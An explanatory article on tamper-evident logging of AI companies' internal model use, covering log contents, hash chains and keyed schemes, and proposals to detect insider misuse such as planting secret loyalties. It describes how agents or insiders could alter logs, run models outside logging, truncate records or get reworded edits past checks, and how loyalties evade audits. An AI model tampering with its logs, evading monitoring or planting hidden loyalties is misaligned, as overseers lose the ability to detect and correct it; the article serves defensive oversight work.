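# Tamper-evident logs of how AI companies use their own models

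## What a log of internal AI use contains and what "tamper-evident" means

A tamper-evident log of internal AI use records what an AI company's own staff and software ask its models to do, and is built so that later changes to the log leave a detectable trace. It serves roughly the same purpose as access logs in a bank or hospital. Investigators read it after something has gone wrong, auditors sample it to check for problems, and both need reason to believe that nobody has edited it.

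Such logs are of interest because staff at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI use new models for weeks or months before customers get them, if customers ever do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, after an early version had been available inside the company since 24 February. According to the same paper, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it.

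### Internal use

Internal use means use of a model by its developer's own staff, or by agents working for the developer, whether or not customers can use the model too. (An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, run commands and carry on without a person typing each step.)

Some definitions of internal deployment are narrower. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Meta counts only models that are available solely to its own personnel. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects this definition and counts any model that a lab uses for "privileged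 tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the lab's research, development or infrastructure.

The broad definition is better for a log. Under the narrow definition, an engineer who uses an unreleased model on the training code is making an internal request, but the same use would no longer be logged once the company releases the model.

Staff get more than early access to models. For research and testing, companies keep helpful-only versions, which lack the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Internal models can also have broader access, which Delaney and colleagues say can include training infrastructure, safety evaluations, security controls and the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Kwon and Casper contrast customers, who use a model through a metered and logged interface, with employees, who may be able to rewrite the system prompt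 (the standing instructions that come before every request).

Hardly anyone outside a company monitors its internal AI use, which produces none of the customer complaints or research findings that a released model does. Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators whether they log all interactions with internal models, which suggests that outsiders can't assume they do.

### One request, followed through

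Suppose an engineer types one sentence asking a coding agent to lower the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) in the second stage of a training script. The harness, the program that runs the agent, adds the system prompt, fetches the script and two configuration files, and sends everything to a server running a particular version of the model. The model replies with a tool call, an instruction to the harness to run a command. The harness runs it and sends back the result. This loop, which can take dozens of calls to the model, continues until the agent has edited the script, run the tests and submitted the change.

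A log entry is the record of one event in that sequence, such as a single request to the model. Taken together, the entries for this job would need to hold something like this:

| Field | In the example | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | The engineer's account, and the identity of the agent acting for it | Who asked? |
| Authority | The reviewer's approval of this particular change | Who allowed it, and did the permission cover this? |
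| Task | "Lower the learning rate in stage two" | What was the work supposed to be? |
| Full input | System prompt, typed sentence, script, both configuration files | What was the model responding to? |
| Model version | The exact version, and whether it was helpful-only | Which model, with which safeguards? |
| Settings | Available tools, permission level, sampling settings | What could the agent have done, and can someone rerun the request? |
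| Tool calls | Every command with its arguments and result | What did the agent do? |
| Output | The reply and the edited script | Does the change match the request, and the script now in use? |
| Time | A timestamp on each step | Did approval come before the change? |

Ordinary computer security rules already require about half of these items. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AU-3 Content of Audit Events*, one institution's version of a US government control, requires the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of anyone involved. The model version and the full input are additions for AI, and people will be tempted to trim the input because it is bulky.

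A log should record more than the sentence an employee types, which may be the least informative part of the interaction. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee who controls the system prompt could instruct a model always to act in that employee's interest, while the visible request would still read "lower the learning rate". Changing a few lines in a training script could also conceivably plant a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition in the next model to serve a particular person or group.

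A log entry can record an action but omit details that an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes actions that a log covers from actions that an auditor can recover from it. Its example is a database call whose entry omits the query and the data returned. The paper also proves that if the record format lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide from the log whether anyone broke the rule, however many events it holds. The log also needs to keep failed attempts. Otherwise, an agent whose first edit failed a policy check, and which then got a reworded version through, looks the same as an agent whose first edit passed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and asks developers to capture reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected. These traces are worth having, but they are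 weaker evidence than the tool calls because a model's written reasoning may not match what drove its behaviour.

An entry in the authority field can easily be weak evidence that someone approved the action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's own chat window logs that a user clicked "confirm" before an email went out, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval. The chat log shows only that someone or something using the account clicked. For the training script, an entry in the code-review system that names the reviewer and the exact edit is better evidence than "approved: yes" written by the agent's harness, though it still doesn't show what the reviewer understood.

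### Hashes, signatures and write-once storage

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from data. If someone changes a single digit in the engineer's entry, say 0.0001 to 0.0002, the new hash looks nothing like the old one. In practice, nobody can construct different data that gives the same hash. So a person who noted the hash on Monday can check on Friday that the entry hasn't changed, without having kept a copy of it.

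This works only if whoever edits the entry cannot also change the recorded hash. If both are stored in the same database, the editor can recompute the hash to match the edited entry.

A signer uses a secret key to produce a digital signature for a piece of data. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that data. Someone without the secret key cannot forge a signature, but a forger who has it, perhaps because they run the logging server, can sign a replacement entry that passes the same check.

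Write-once storage accepts new data but does not let anyone overwrite existing data. A recordable CD does this physically. Storage software can do it with a lock that blocks deletion until a set date, but the lock gives much less protection if an administrator can switch it off.

Write-once storage makes a log tamper-resistant, meaning its entries are hard to change. A log is tamper-evident when someone who holds the right check value can detect a changed, deleted or reordered entry, even if the change was easy to make. Hashing each entry separately is not enough, because someone who deletes an entry can delete its hash too. A hash chain makes deletions detectable because each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash. Neither term means tamper-proof, which Zhao lists among the things that no audit evidence can establish about a log.

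*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a definition of tamper-evident audit trails under which gaps are also detectable. This is true when someone removes entries, but not when events never reached the log.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Integrity means that entries have not changed since they were recorded. Completeness means that the log holds every event it should. Truthfulness means that each entry was accurate when it was recorded. Confidentiality means that only people with a legitimate reason can read the log. Hashes and signatures protect integrity, but a log can have perfect integrity and still lack any of the other three properties.

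Another part of Zhao's invented case concerns completeness. An agent's log records three external emails with attachments, its signatures are valid and its hash chain verifies. The mail gateway's own log records four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Someone reading only the agent's log could not tell which of these happened, or even that there was a fourth email.

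Zhao turns this into a general argument. Two histories of the same month could be identical except that in one of them the agent also did something forbidden and left it out of its log. An auditor who reads only that log sees the same entries in both cases and has to give the same verdict, so the log alone can never justify the verdict "every action complied", though a single authentic entry may be enough to refute it. The argument generously assumes that the company omits events but never invents them. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for a tamper-evident agent log, lists completeness as a non-goal.

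The engineer could lie by describing the job as "routine clean-up", and the hash would preserve that description unchanged. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the software version of this. It added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding agent's harness, and then made aider write false entries. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

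That result is nearly true by construction, because a chain covers whatever the program adds to it. Dai and colleagues found a more worrying problem without looking for it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that they ran exactly as released, saved records with missing tool calls on 19 of 28 runs in one of their test sets. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, for instance, the harness refused the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. Each record looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they kept a second record outside the harness. Most software did better. Of the 365 unaltered records that they compared with an outside record, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

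Confidentiality conflicts with the other goals of a log. A more useful entry for the training script contains more unreleased code and internal instructions, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log becomes a high-value target. Even a log with flawless integrity could leak the company's secrets if every employee can read it. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) suggests keeping hashes and redacted summaries in the main log, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that an input produced later matches the original, but not to recover an input that the company has deleted.

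### Who might want to change the log

An outside intruder can reach whatever the stolen account or machine can reach. If that includes the log, an attacker who has taken over an agent could erase the evidence of the takeover, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes. Entries already copied to a separate system survive unless the intruder breaks into that system too.

An ordinary employee usually can't edit stored entries and has little need to, because it is easier to misdescribe the task, use a colleague's session or reach the model through an unlogged route. Hashing doesn't protect against these methods because they happen before it begins.

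Administrators of the logging system can delete entries, stop collection for an hour, shorten the retention period or restore an old backup, and they may hold the signing key. Having somebody else keep the check values helps a great deal against tampering by administrators.

A senior executive may have no password to any of these systems and still have the most control over them, because they can give administrators orders or exempt a project from logging altogether. A draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, describes the general problem that the operator of a log can change it. When the suspect runs the company, a check value held by a colleague offers little protection against tampering. One held outside the company offers much more, but it still won't reveal a project that was exempted from logging.

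The agent itself may also be able to tamper with the log. Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies would give internal systems permission to read, write and execute on their own oversight mechanisms, but noted that in 2025 there was no public evidence about what access companies actually gave. An agent with write access to the harness could change the code that writes new entries without touching old ones. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the record. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves.

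### Reading the log afterwards and watching live

Live monitoring examines a request while it is running and can stop it, whereas a post-hoc audit examines the record when it is too late to intervene. For example, a monitor that flags an edit to a training script can hold the edit until a person has looked at it. An audit three weeks later may find the same edit after the training run is over, when the company can only work out who made it and decide what to do about the model.

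An auditor can follow up a tip or review together fifty small requests from one account that each looked harmless, whereas a monitor has to decide quickly from what it can see at that moment. The same entries can serve both monitoring and auditing, and the Singapore Consensus recommends running alerts on audit data. Speed does not seem to be much of an obstacle. In tests that Nian and colleagues report, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Both uses need an entry written when the event happens. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* notes that compliance guidance requires this, rather than a record reconstructed after the whole job is done. Otherwise, an agent that crashes or is shut down halfway through editing the script would leave no record of what it had already changed.

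## The proposal to log internal use against misuse by insiders

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, proposes that AI companies log and review internal use to catch misuse by their own staff, including senior executives. The report, from the research organisation Forethought, is about how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country. It is long and covers logging in only a few sentences, but they are fairly specific about what reviewers should look at.

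### Secret loyalties and unmonitored access

A secretly loyal model serves a person or group called its principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, names hostile states and AI company executives as possible principals. In the simplest kind of secret loyalty, a trigger phrase sets off one planned behaviour. The most worrying kind is a model that works out how to help its principal in any situation. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judged that models couldn't yet do this but might be able to soon.

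Forethought argues that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would have been very hard in 2025 because it required so much technical work. That protection goes away once AI systems do the research and engineering. A chief executive could order those systems to make the next model loyal to the chief executive, and that model would help build its successor. Several generations later, governments and armies could be using software that contains the loyalty, without any employee ever having seen the original order.

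Forethought also worries about who can use helpful-only models, which refuse no requests. It expects companies to restrict access as the models become more dangerous, but doubts that the restrictions would bind a chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability. The executive would then have expert help with hacking or political strategy, and colleagues might not know how capable the model was.

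All of this depends on AI far more capable than anything available when Forethought wrote its report. The report cites the view of many researchers and industry leaders that AI could surpass human experts within five or ten years. The most important capability here is AI developing its own successors with no human direction or review, and companies now expect that sooner, between 2027 and 2028, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). These companies have products to sell, which may bias their forecasts, but a logging system also takes time to build.

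Forethought considers company leaders the most likely culprits, while Banerjee and Aarne think foreign states are the most likely attackers and rate insiders "moderately likely". Banerjee and Aarne still single out executives for scrutiny, because an executive can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence an internal review. They also worry about junior engineers, because these engineers work directly on training data and model weights and attract less attention than executives.

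A record of who ordered the work on a model is more valuable if a company cannot reliably detect hidden loyalties by testing the finished model or inspecting its training data. Both methods can fail. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available model, to encourage extreme harmful actions in favour of one politician under narrow conditions and to behave normally otherwise. Audits that could only question the models and read their answers mostly missed the loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack in which a language model acting as judge could not pick out the poisoned training examples, even after the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

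### What Forethought asks companies to log

Forethought proposes that companies log internal use and review the logs for signs that someone tried to insert a secret loyalty into a model or get around the company's security. Models should also refuse to help with either, and monitors should watch requests live. Forethought wants logging as well because a single conversation often doesn't reveal the user's intent. Looking for a security hole, for example, is the first step both in fixing it and in exploiting it. Some patterns appear only over many sessions, so the reviewer should look at activity over time, together with the user's role and duties.

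The report suggests tighter controls for helpful-only models. Companies could offer them only through interfaces that log and monitor use, or require permission from several people. They could also avoid training such models.

AI research poses a harder problem because many legitimate tasks resemble misuse. A team that wants to measure a model's dangerous abilities may need a version without safeguards, which a misuser would also want. Forethought suggests allowing these dual-use tasks by default, logging them, and later reviewing them carefully against the requester's official duties. Alternatively, models could decline such tasks until several people have signed off. Jobs that use a lot of compute (processing power) should require more signatures and a deeper review, since they are more likely to produce a powerful model that lacks safeguards or has a loyalty nobody else can detect.

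The call to share full transcripts covers only general abilities such as strategy and persuasion, which Forethought would rather see companies release to the public, or at least to a range of trusted parties. If a company keeps such an ability to itself, Forethought says it should save the logs and transcripts and give them to several of those parties, which could include its board, auditors, regulators, legislators from more than one political party and journalists. For AI research, Forethought asks companies to tell trusted outsiders who is using the systems, for what, and with how much compute, and to publish a redacted version. An outsider could use that summary to spot a strange project, but would need the underlying log entries to find out what the project did.

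Forethought presents all of these as candidate rules and admits to significant uncertainty about which would work best.

Review is of little use if the suspect can edit the record first. Banerjee and Aarne ask for "tamper-proof logging", though no design can make a log completely tamper-proof. They also want several people to authorise each new model before the company deploys it. The log should then show who approved the model, what tests it went through and how it was meant to behave. Forethought proposes a similar safeguard for model weights, in which the company would hash them straight after training, store the hash in several safe places, and check regularly that the weights still match it. A log needs a more elaborate version of this because it keeps growing.

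### A fine-tuning request, with and without its context

Suppose a reviewer finds this request in the log: "Fine-tune a copy of the model on the attached conversations so that it sides with the person named in them." (To fine-tune a model is to train it further on a smaller set of examples.)

The request is ambiguous on its own. It could come from someone making a fictional character for a game, a safety team that needs a disloyal model to practise on, or someone trying to create a secret loyalty. Reading the attached conversations would help, but might not settle which it is, because a realistic test model may well favour a real person.

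The reviewer then looks up who sent it and what the job used. Here are two invented possibilities:

| Record | If an auditing researcher sent it | If a senior executive sent it |
|---|---|---|
| Official duties | Building test models with hidden loyalties | Running the company, with no role in training |
| Project file | A study that the team's head approved beforehand | None |
| Model | A small, openly available one | The helpful-only version of the newest model |
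| Compute | 40 GPU-hours | 60,000 GPU-hours |
| Result | The team tested the copy and deleted it | The copy is still running on company servers |

(A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one of the processors used for AI.)

In the researcher's case, the reviewer can confirm the study with the team's head and move on. The executive's case proves nothing yet, since the executive may have wanted a demonstration or someone else may have used the account. But the reviewer can now ask specific questions, starting with what the copy is for and who else knew about it.

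The compute figure is probably the most useful row in the table. A requester could describe a job as a quick experiment, but a figure of 60,000 GPU-hours would show that it wasn't one. The figure should come from a scheduling system that the requester doesn't write to.

Comparing a request with the user's official duties is less dependable. A researcher's job is narrow enough for a request to fall outside it, but a chief executive can plausibly claim an interest in almost anything the company does, so the check works worst on the people Forethought fears most. It also depends on records of roles and approvals, which need the same protection against later changes as the log.

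### The argument for watching what people type

Forethought wants companies to review patterns of activity in general. A more specific argument holds that, for secret loyalties, reviewers can concentrate on the messages that people send to AI systems. It has four premises:

1. Secret loyalties become most dangerous once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, because a loyal model can then pass its loyalty on to its successors. An attacker has reason to wait until then.
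2. Inserting a loyalty that lasts is too difficult for one person working alone, so the attacker would probably get an automated researcher to do it.
3. The attacker still has to tell the automated researcher what to do, in something close to ordinary language and in enough detail to get the right result.
4. People can understand such a message even when the AI's own work has become too complex for them to check.

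The conclusion is that the best place to look for attempted misuse is in the instructions people give the AI, and that this doesn't require understanding everything the AI does afterwards.

If the argument holds, there is much less to review. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. People could not read everything those agents produce, but the instructions that staff type amount to a tiny fraction of that volume.

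The second premise is the most doubtful. Two people, Lamerton and Roger, trained narrow loyalties into models of up to 32 billion parameters by ordinary fine-tuning. An insider who wants only a narrow loyalty may therefore not need an automated researcher, in which case there may be no revealing instruction to find. The premise is more convincing for a broad loyalty in a company's main model, which would be much harder to insert because it would have to survive further training and get past several teams.

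The third premise may weaken over time. As models improve, they can do more with a short statement of the goal, so the typed message could contain less information just as the stakes go up. Logging the files and standing instructions sent with the message would reduce this loss, which is another reason to log the full input.

### When research looks like misuse

Safety researchers sometimes make secretly loyal models on purpose. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls for reproducible examples, ranging from narrow triggers to loyalties that the model applies with its own judgment, and for tests of which attacks would work. A reviewer who flagged every request to build such a model would mostly flag safety researchers.

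Checking the request against the person's role answers much of this objection, as the table shows. It helps least with safety researchers, because making such models is their job. For them, the reviewer has to check what happened to the model afterwards and whether it stayed inside the study. This is easier with Banerjee and Aarne's deployment rule, which requires someone independent to verify that the model going into use is the one the company authorised. With that rule in place, a reviewer can be fairly relaxed about odd-looking research on models that never leave the laboratory.

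### Plans made of harmless pieces

Forethought wants logs as well as live monitoring mainly because a plan spread over many requests may contain no single request that looks wrong.

The reviewer still has to know which entries belong together. Grouping them by account is easy, but grouping them by purpose takes judgment, especially when several people or agents worked on the same job. An automated reviewer could do the first pass, though it might be a version of the model under suspicion. Forethought similarly argues that model audits are unreliable if the AI systems doing them could also have secret loyalties. Using another company's model would reduce this risk, but would expose very sensitive material to a competitor's system.

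### Models that run outside the log

Someone who holds a model's weights may be able to run the model outside the logged interface, leaving no entry in the log. Fine-tuning adds to the problem. Forethought concedes that any fine-tuning could produce a model that ignores its original rules, and that technical staff routinely fine-tune models for their work. It says defending against this needs more research.

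The obvious response is to control the weights strictly and compare the log with records kept elsewhere, such as those of compute use. The comparison works less well for small jobs than for large ones. That may be tolerable if Forethought is right that the worst projects need a lot of compute, but Lamerton and Roger's smallest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so not every loyalty takes much compute to create.

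### Suspects who control the log

Executives can give orders to the people who run the log, and Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that developers apply "zero-trust governance" to the training pipeline, meaning access rules that don't assume anyone is acting in good faith, and that these rules cover executives. Such a policy is easy to write, but enforcing it still requires someone to refuse an executive.

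Forethought's best answer is to divide the records and the authority among several parties. If the board and an outside auditor each hold a copy of the transcripts, deleting the company's copy achieves little, and any difference between the copies is evidence of tampering. An outside witness who holds only a check value can also detect changes, without seeing the company's secrets. Once the arrangement is running, removing it would be noticed, because an auditor who receives transcripts every week will see that they have stopped. Forethought also expects other powerful people to resist losing their access.

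Cross-checking doesn't help with a project that the executive exempted from logging, because every copy of the log has the same gap. Dividing model development among several teams, as Forethought recommends, gives some protection, because each team knows part of the work first-hand and can notice when the log omits it. That protection shrinks as AI agents take over the teams' jobs. Forethought sensibly wants different people to stay in charge of different stages even after full automation, but a company under competitive pressure might consider this too expensive and too slow.

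### Actions without a human instruction

The argument for watching inputs holds only if a person ordered the harmful act. A misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend, could tamper with its successor without being told to, and reviewers could then read every message staff typed and find nothing wrong.

An attacker has to give the first instruction to create a secret loyalty, but a loyal model can then pass the loyalty on to later models without being told again. The log entry for that first instruction may therefore be the only direct evidence, and it may have been written years before anyone suspects a problem. A company that deletes its logs after twelve months could lose that evidence.

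Agents already do a lot of work with little direction. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own measure, up from less than 1% in February 2026. They also describe an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people contributed little beyond the overall direction. A log of human messages from that project would be short and contain almost nothing about the experiments.

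Companies should therefore log outputs and tool calls as well as human instructions, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend. But this again produces more material than people can read. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, which is about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. Human instructions are still worth reading first, because there are few of them and intent is easier to judge in them.

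### Whether a log would deter anyone

An imperfect log can still be useful if it deters insiders from attempting misuse. Deliberate misuse may be easier to prevent than accidental misalignment, partly because a human attacker who fears an audit risks their career, reputation and possibly their freedom, while a training process can't be deterred this way.

Let *p* be the chance that an insider who misuses a model is caught, *L* what they lose if caught and *G* what they gain if not. Assuming the misuse succeeds whenever it goes undetected, it stops being worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, which means *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). For an engineer with a grudge, the loss may be four times the gain, so a chance above 20% is enough to deter them. For someone who thinks they could end up running a country, the gain may be 99 times the loss, so deterring them would take a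 chance above 99%, which no log described so far offers.

Forethought's partial reply is that many people who might seize power are opportunists. They would act if they happened to have unmonitored access to a powerful model, but wouldn't spend years dismantling safeguards to get it. That seems plausible for most people, though Forethought offers little direct evidence for it. If Forethought is right, even a log that a determined executive could switch off would prevent some attempts.

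Insiders must also face a real penalty. Banerjee and Aarne note that US economic espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. They know of no court that has tested it on employees who subvert a model through authorized access. Forethought says that inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal at all, so rules would have to prohibit it separately. A company can dismiss an engineer under its own rules, but an executive risks a penalty only if the evidence reaches someone with the power to act on it, such as the board or a regulator.

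How much work logging adds will affect whether companies keep doing it. Banerjee and Aarne say that many of the security measures they recommend slow people down enough to put companies off adopting them. Forethought says that a safeguard that barely affects researchers' work is easier to introduce and harder for a leader to justify removing. Logging barely affects their work, since writing an entry takes an engineer almost no effort. Reviewing the entries takes most of the effort, so companies are more likely to cut the review than the logging.

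## Hash-chained logs: the Schneier and Kelsey design

A hash chain is the simplest way to make a log tamper-evident, but it is weak on its own. In the 1990s, cryptographers strengthened it with secret keys that change after every entry.

### A chain of four requests

In a hash chain, the program that writes entry *i* also stores a chain value:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h(0) is a fixed starting value, for instance all zeros. Each chain value depends on every earlier entry.

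Here is an invented log of four requests to a model. Its chain values are also invented, and much shorter than real ones (a SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long). Somebody later edits entry 2 to read "Fine-tune a copy of the model so that it sounds more polite".

| Entry | Original request | Chain value when written | Recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Lower the learning rate in stage two" | 3f9a | 3f9a |
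| 2 | "Fine-tune a copy of the model so that it sides with the person named in the file" | b71c | 08e4 |
| 3 | "Run the safety tests on the new version" | 52d0 | c96b |
| 4 | "List yesterday's failed jobs" | e8a7 | 417f |

Nobody changed entries 3 and 4, but their recomputed values also differ, because h(3) is computed partly from h(2), and h(4) partly from h(3). Someone who recorded only e8a7 can therefore check all four entries.

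A checker who has only the log can detect an edit only if the editor failed to recompute every stored value from the edited entry to the end. If the editor changed the text of entry 2 and left the stored values alone, the mismatch appears at entry 2. If the editor also corrected h(2), it appears at entry 3. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 also breaks the chain.

An operator who can write to the whole file only has to store 08e4, c96b and 417f, and the altered log will pass every check. A program could do the same for millions of entries in minutes.

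Deleting entries from the end is even easier. If the operator deletes entries 3 and 4, the remaining two form a valid chain that ends in b71c. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that anyone who holds a later entry can detect the deletion, but when one operator controls the log, there may be no such person.

One solution is to give chain values to witnesses outside the company, and the other is to protect the entries with a secret that the logging machine no longer has.

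### Keys that change after every entry

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short value computed from data and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can compute the right code for altered data. Unlike a digital signature, a MAC uses the same key for making and checking, so anyone who can check a code can also forge one.

Adding a MAC to every entry doesn't help much if the key stays the same. The logging machine has to keep the key in memory, so an intruder who takes over the machine will find it and can then recompute the MACs for the whole log.

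The solution is to use each key for only one entry. After writing entry *i*, the machine computes the next key as A(i+1) = H(A(i)) and erases A(i). Anyone who obtains A(i) can compute all the later keys but can't reverse the hash to recover earlier ones.

This achieves what the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named forward integrity in 1997, meaning that an intruder who steals the current key still cannot alter earlier entries without detection. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* credits them as the first to define the forward-integrity requirements for audit logs, which also include detecting deleted and reordered entries. Bellare and Yee's design combined changing keys with numbered entries.

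### The full scheme

Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) combines a hash chain with changing keys and adds encryption. An earlier conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the formulas. The two main parties in the scheme are a logging machine that somebody might break into and a trusted machine that it contacts only occasionally. In an AI company, the logging machine could be the server that receives requests for a model.

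For entry *j*, let D(j) be the data, W(j) the type of entry and A(j) the current authentication key. The logging machine then does the following:

1. It derives an encryption key, K(j) = H("Encryption Key", W(j), A(j)).
2. It encrypts the data with that key, which gives C(j).
3. It extends the chain: Y(j) = H(Y(j−1), C(j), W(j)).
4. It authenticates the chain value: Z(j) = MAC of Y(j) under the key A(j).
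5. It stores W(j), C(j), Y(j) and Z(j) as the log entry.
6. It computes the next key, A(j+1) = H("Increment Hash", A(j)), and erases A(j) and K(j).

The quoted words are fixed labels that make the encryption key and the next authentication key different, even though both derive from A(j).

The chain covers the encrypted data, so an auditor can check it without reading the entries. To read particular entries, the auditor asks the trusted machine for their encryption keys. An AI company could use the entry type to let one auditor read requests about model training and another read requests about customer data. An auditor who gives the wrong type to get around this restriction receives a key that doesn't work, because each key is derived from the entry's type.

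### Who holds the first key

The scheme's security depends on keeping A(0) secret, because anyone who has it can compute every later key. In the version that Schneier and Kelsey work through, the logging machine picks A(0) at random and sends it, encrypted, to the trusted machine. The logging machine keeps no readable copy, so only the trusted machine can recompute the keys and check the codes.

Suppose an intruder takes over just before the logging machine writes entry 100. The intruder finds A(100) in memory and entries up to 99 on the disk, and wants to change entry 60. The intruder can recompute the chain values Y(60) to Y(99), since they involve no secret. But the new Y(60) needs a new code, which requires A(60), and recovering A(60) from A(100) would mean reversing the hash forty times, when nobody knows how to reverse it even once. The same problem applies to the codes for entries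 61 to 99, and to changing any other entry from 1 to 99. The intruder can delete these entries but can't write convincing replacements.

An intruder who arrives after the machine has written an entry but before it has updated the key can forge that entry but no earlier one. The scheme also assumes that the machine erases its old keys. This can be hard to ensure on a rented cloud server, where a routine snapshot of memory may preserve a key for months.

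An intruder might also delete the entire log and claim that it never existed. To prevent this, the two machines exchange messages when a log opens, so the trusted machine knows which logs should exist. The logging machine records the reply. If no valid reply arrives in time, it records that instead and closes the log. When logging ends, it writes a closing entry and erases the last key. An intruder who arrives later has no key, and so can't forge the earlier closing entry that a shortened log would need.

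### What an intruder can still do

Once an intruder controls the logging machine, they can make it record whatever they want. Schneier and Kelsey consider this the main limitation of their scheme. A successful attack may leave no entry, and the intruder might stage a fake attack hours later to mislead investigators about the time of the real one. Investigators therefore can't tell from the log alone which entries came before the break-in, and need other evidence, such as network records from a different machine.

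Checking only the latest code can also miss tampering, as Ma and Tsudik showed. Schneier and Kelsey reasoned that a correct code on the latest chain value in effect authenticates everything before it, so an auditor need only send the last Y and Z to the trusted machine. But suppose an intruder breaks in at entry 100, edits entry 60 and recomputes the chain from entry 60 onwards. The codes Z(60) to Z(99) are now wrong, but the intruder has A(100) and can produce correct codes from entry 100 onwards. An auditor who checks only the code on entry 150 will see nothing wrong, whereas one who has the trusted machine check every code will find forty failures. Decrypting the log could also expose the edit, since the intruder never had the old encryption keys and the replacement for entry 60 will probably decrypt to nonsense.

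Truncation is the more serious gap. It is also the attack an intruder would most naturally try, since the entries just before the break-in are the incriminating ones. If the intruder cuts the log from 99 entries to 80, all 80 codes are still valid, and the trusted machine cannot determine how many entries there should be. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that the trusted machine would detect the deletion at its next contact. Ma and Tsudik disagree, and they seem right about an open log on a quiet machine.

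On a busy machine the attack is harder to hide. The attacker can't add entries to the shortened log, because entry 81 would need A(81), which the machine has already erased. If a model server handles requests all day but its log shows none after 14:05, that would attract attention. The machine could also write an empty entry every minute, so that a cut would at least leave a suspicious gap. Ma and Tsudik reject a related idea, logging every event at a fixed rate, as wasteful, but an occasional extra entry adds almost no overhead.

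Ma and Tsudik propose a single aggregate tag for the whole log. After each entry, the machine combines the entry's authentication code with the tag and discards the code. An intruder who wants to remove the last 19 entries must also remove their codes from the tag, but has neither those codes nor the keys to recompute them. The tag also takes up much less space than Schneier and Kelsey's hash and code, which Ma and Tsudik estimate need at least 64 bytes per entry. The difference in space matters for a medical implant, but hardly for an AI company.

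With only one tag, a failed check doesn't show which entry is wrong. Keeping the individual codes as well would solve this, but would also let an intruder rebuild the tag for a shorter log unless the design prevents it.

### A forger with the first key

The trusted machine holds the first key, so it can compute all the later keys and use them to check or forge any entry. The codes therefore can't settle a dispute between whoever runs that machine and anyone else. If the company's own security team runs it, an executive could order the team to rewrite the whole log with valid codes. If an outside auditor runs it, the company can object that the auditor could have made up the evidence.

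Schneier and Kelsey suggest splitting A(0) into shares held by several machines, so that some minimum number must cooperate to recover it. At an AI company, the board, the auditor and the security team could each hold one share, and any two of them would have to cooperate to check the log. Two of them could still conspire to forge it. Ma and Tsudik give the auditor and the trusted server separate tags, made from different first keys, so that an auditor who tampers with the log can't produce a matching tag for the server.

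Public-key cryptography removes the problem because the key that checks a signature can't produce one. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses this property to separate creating a log from verifying it. Ma and Tsudik note that the design is still vulnerable to truncation.

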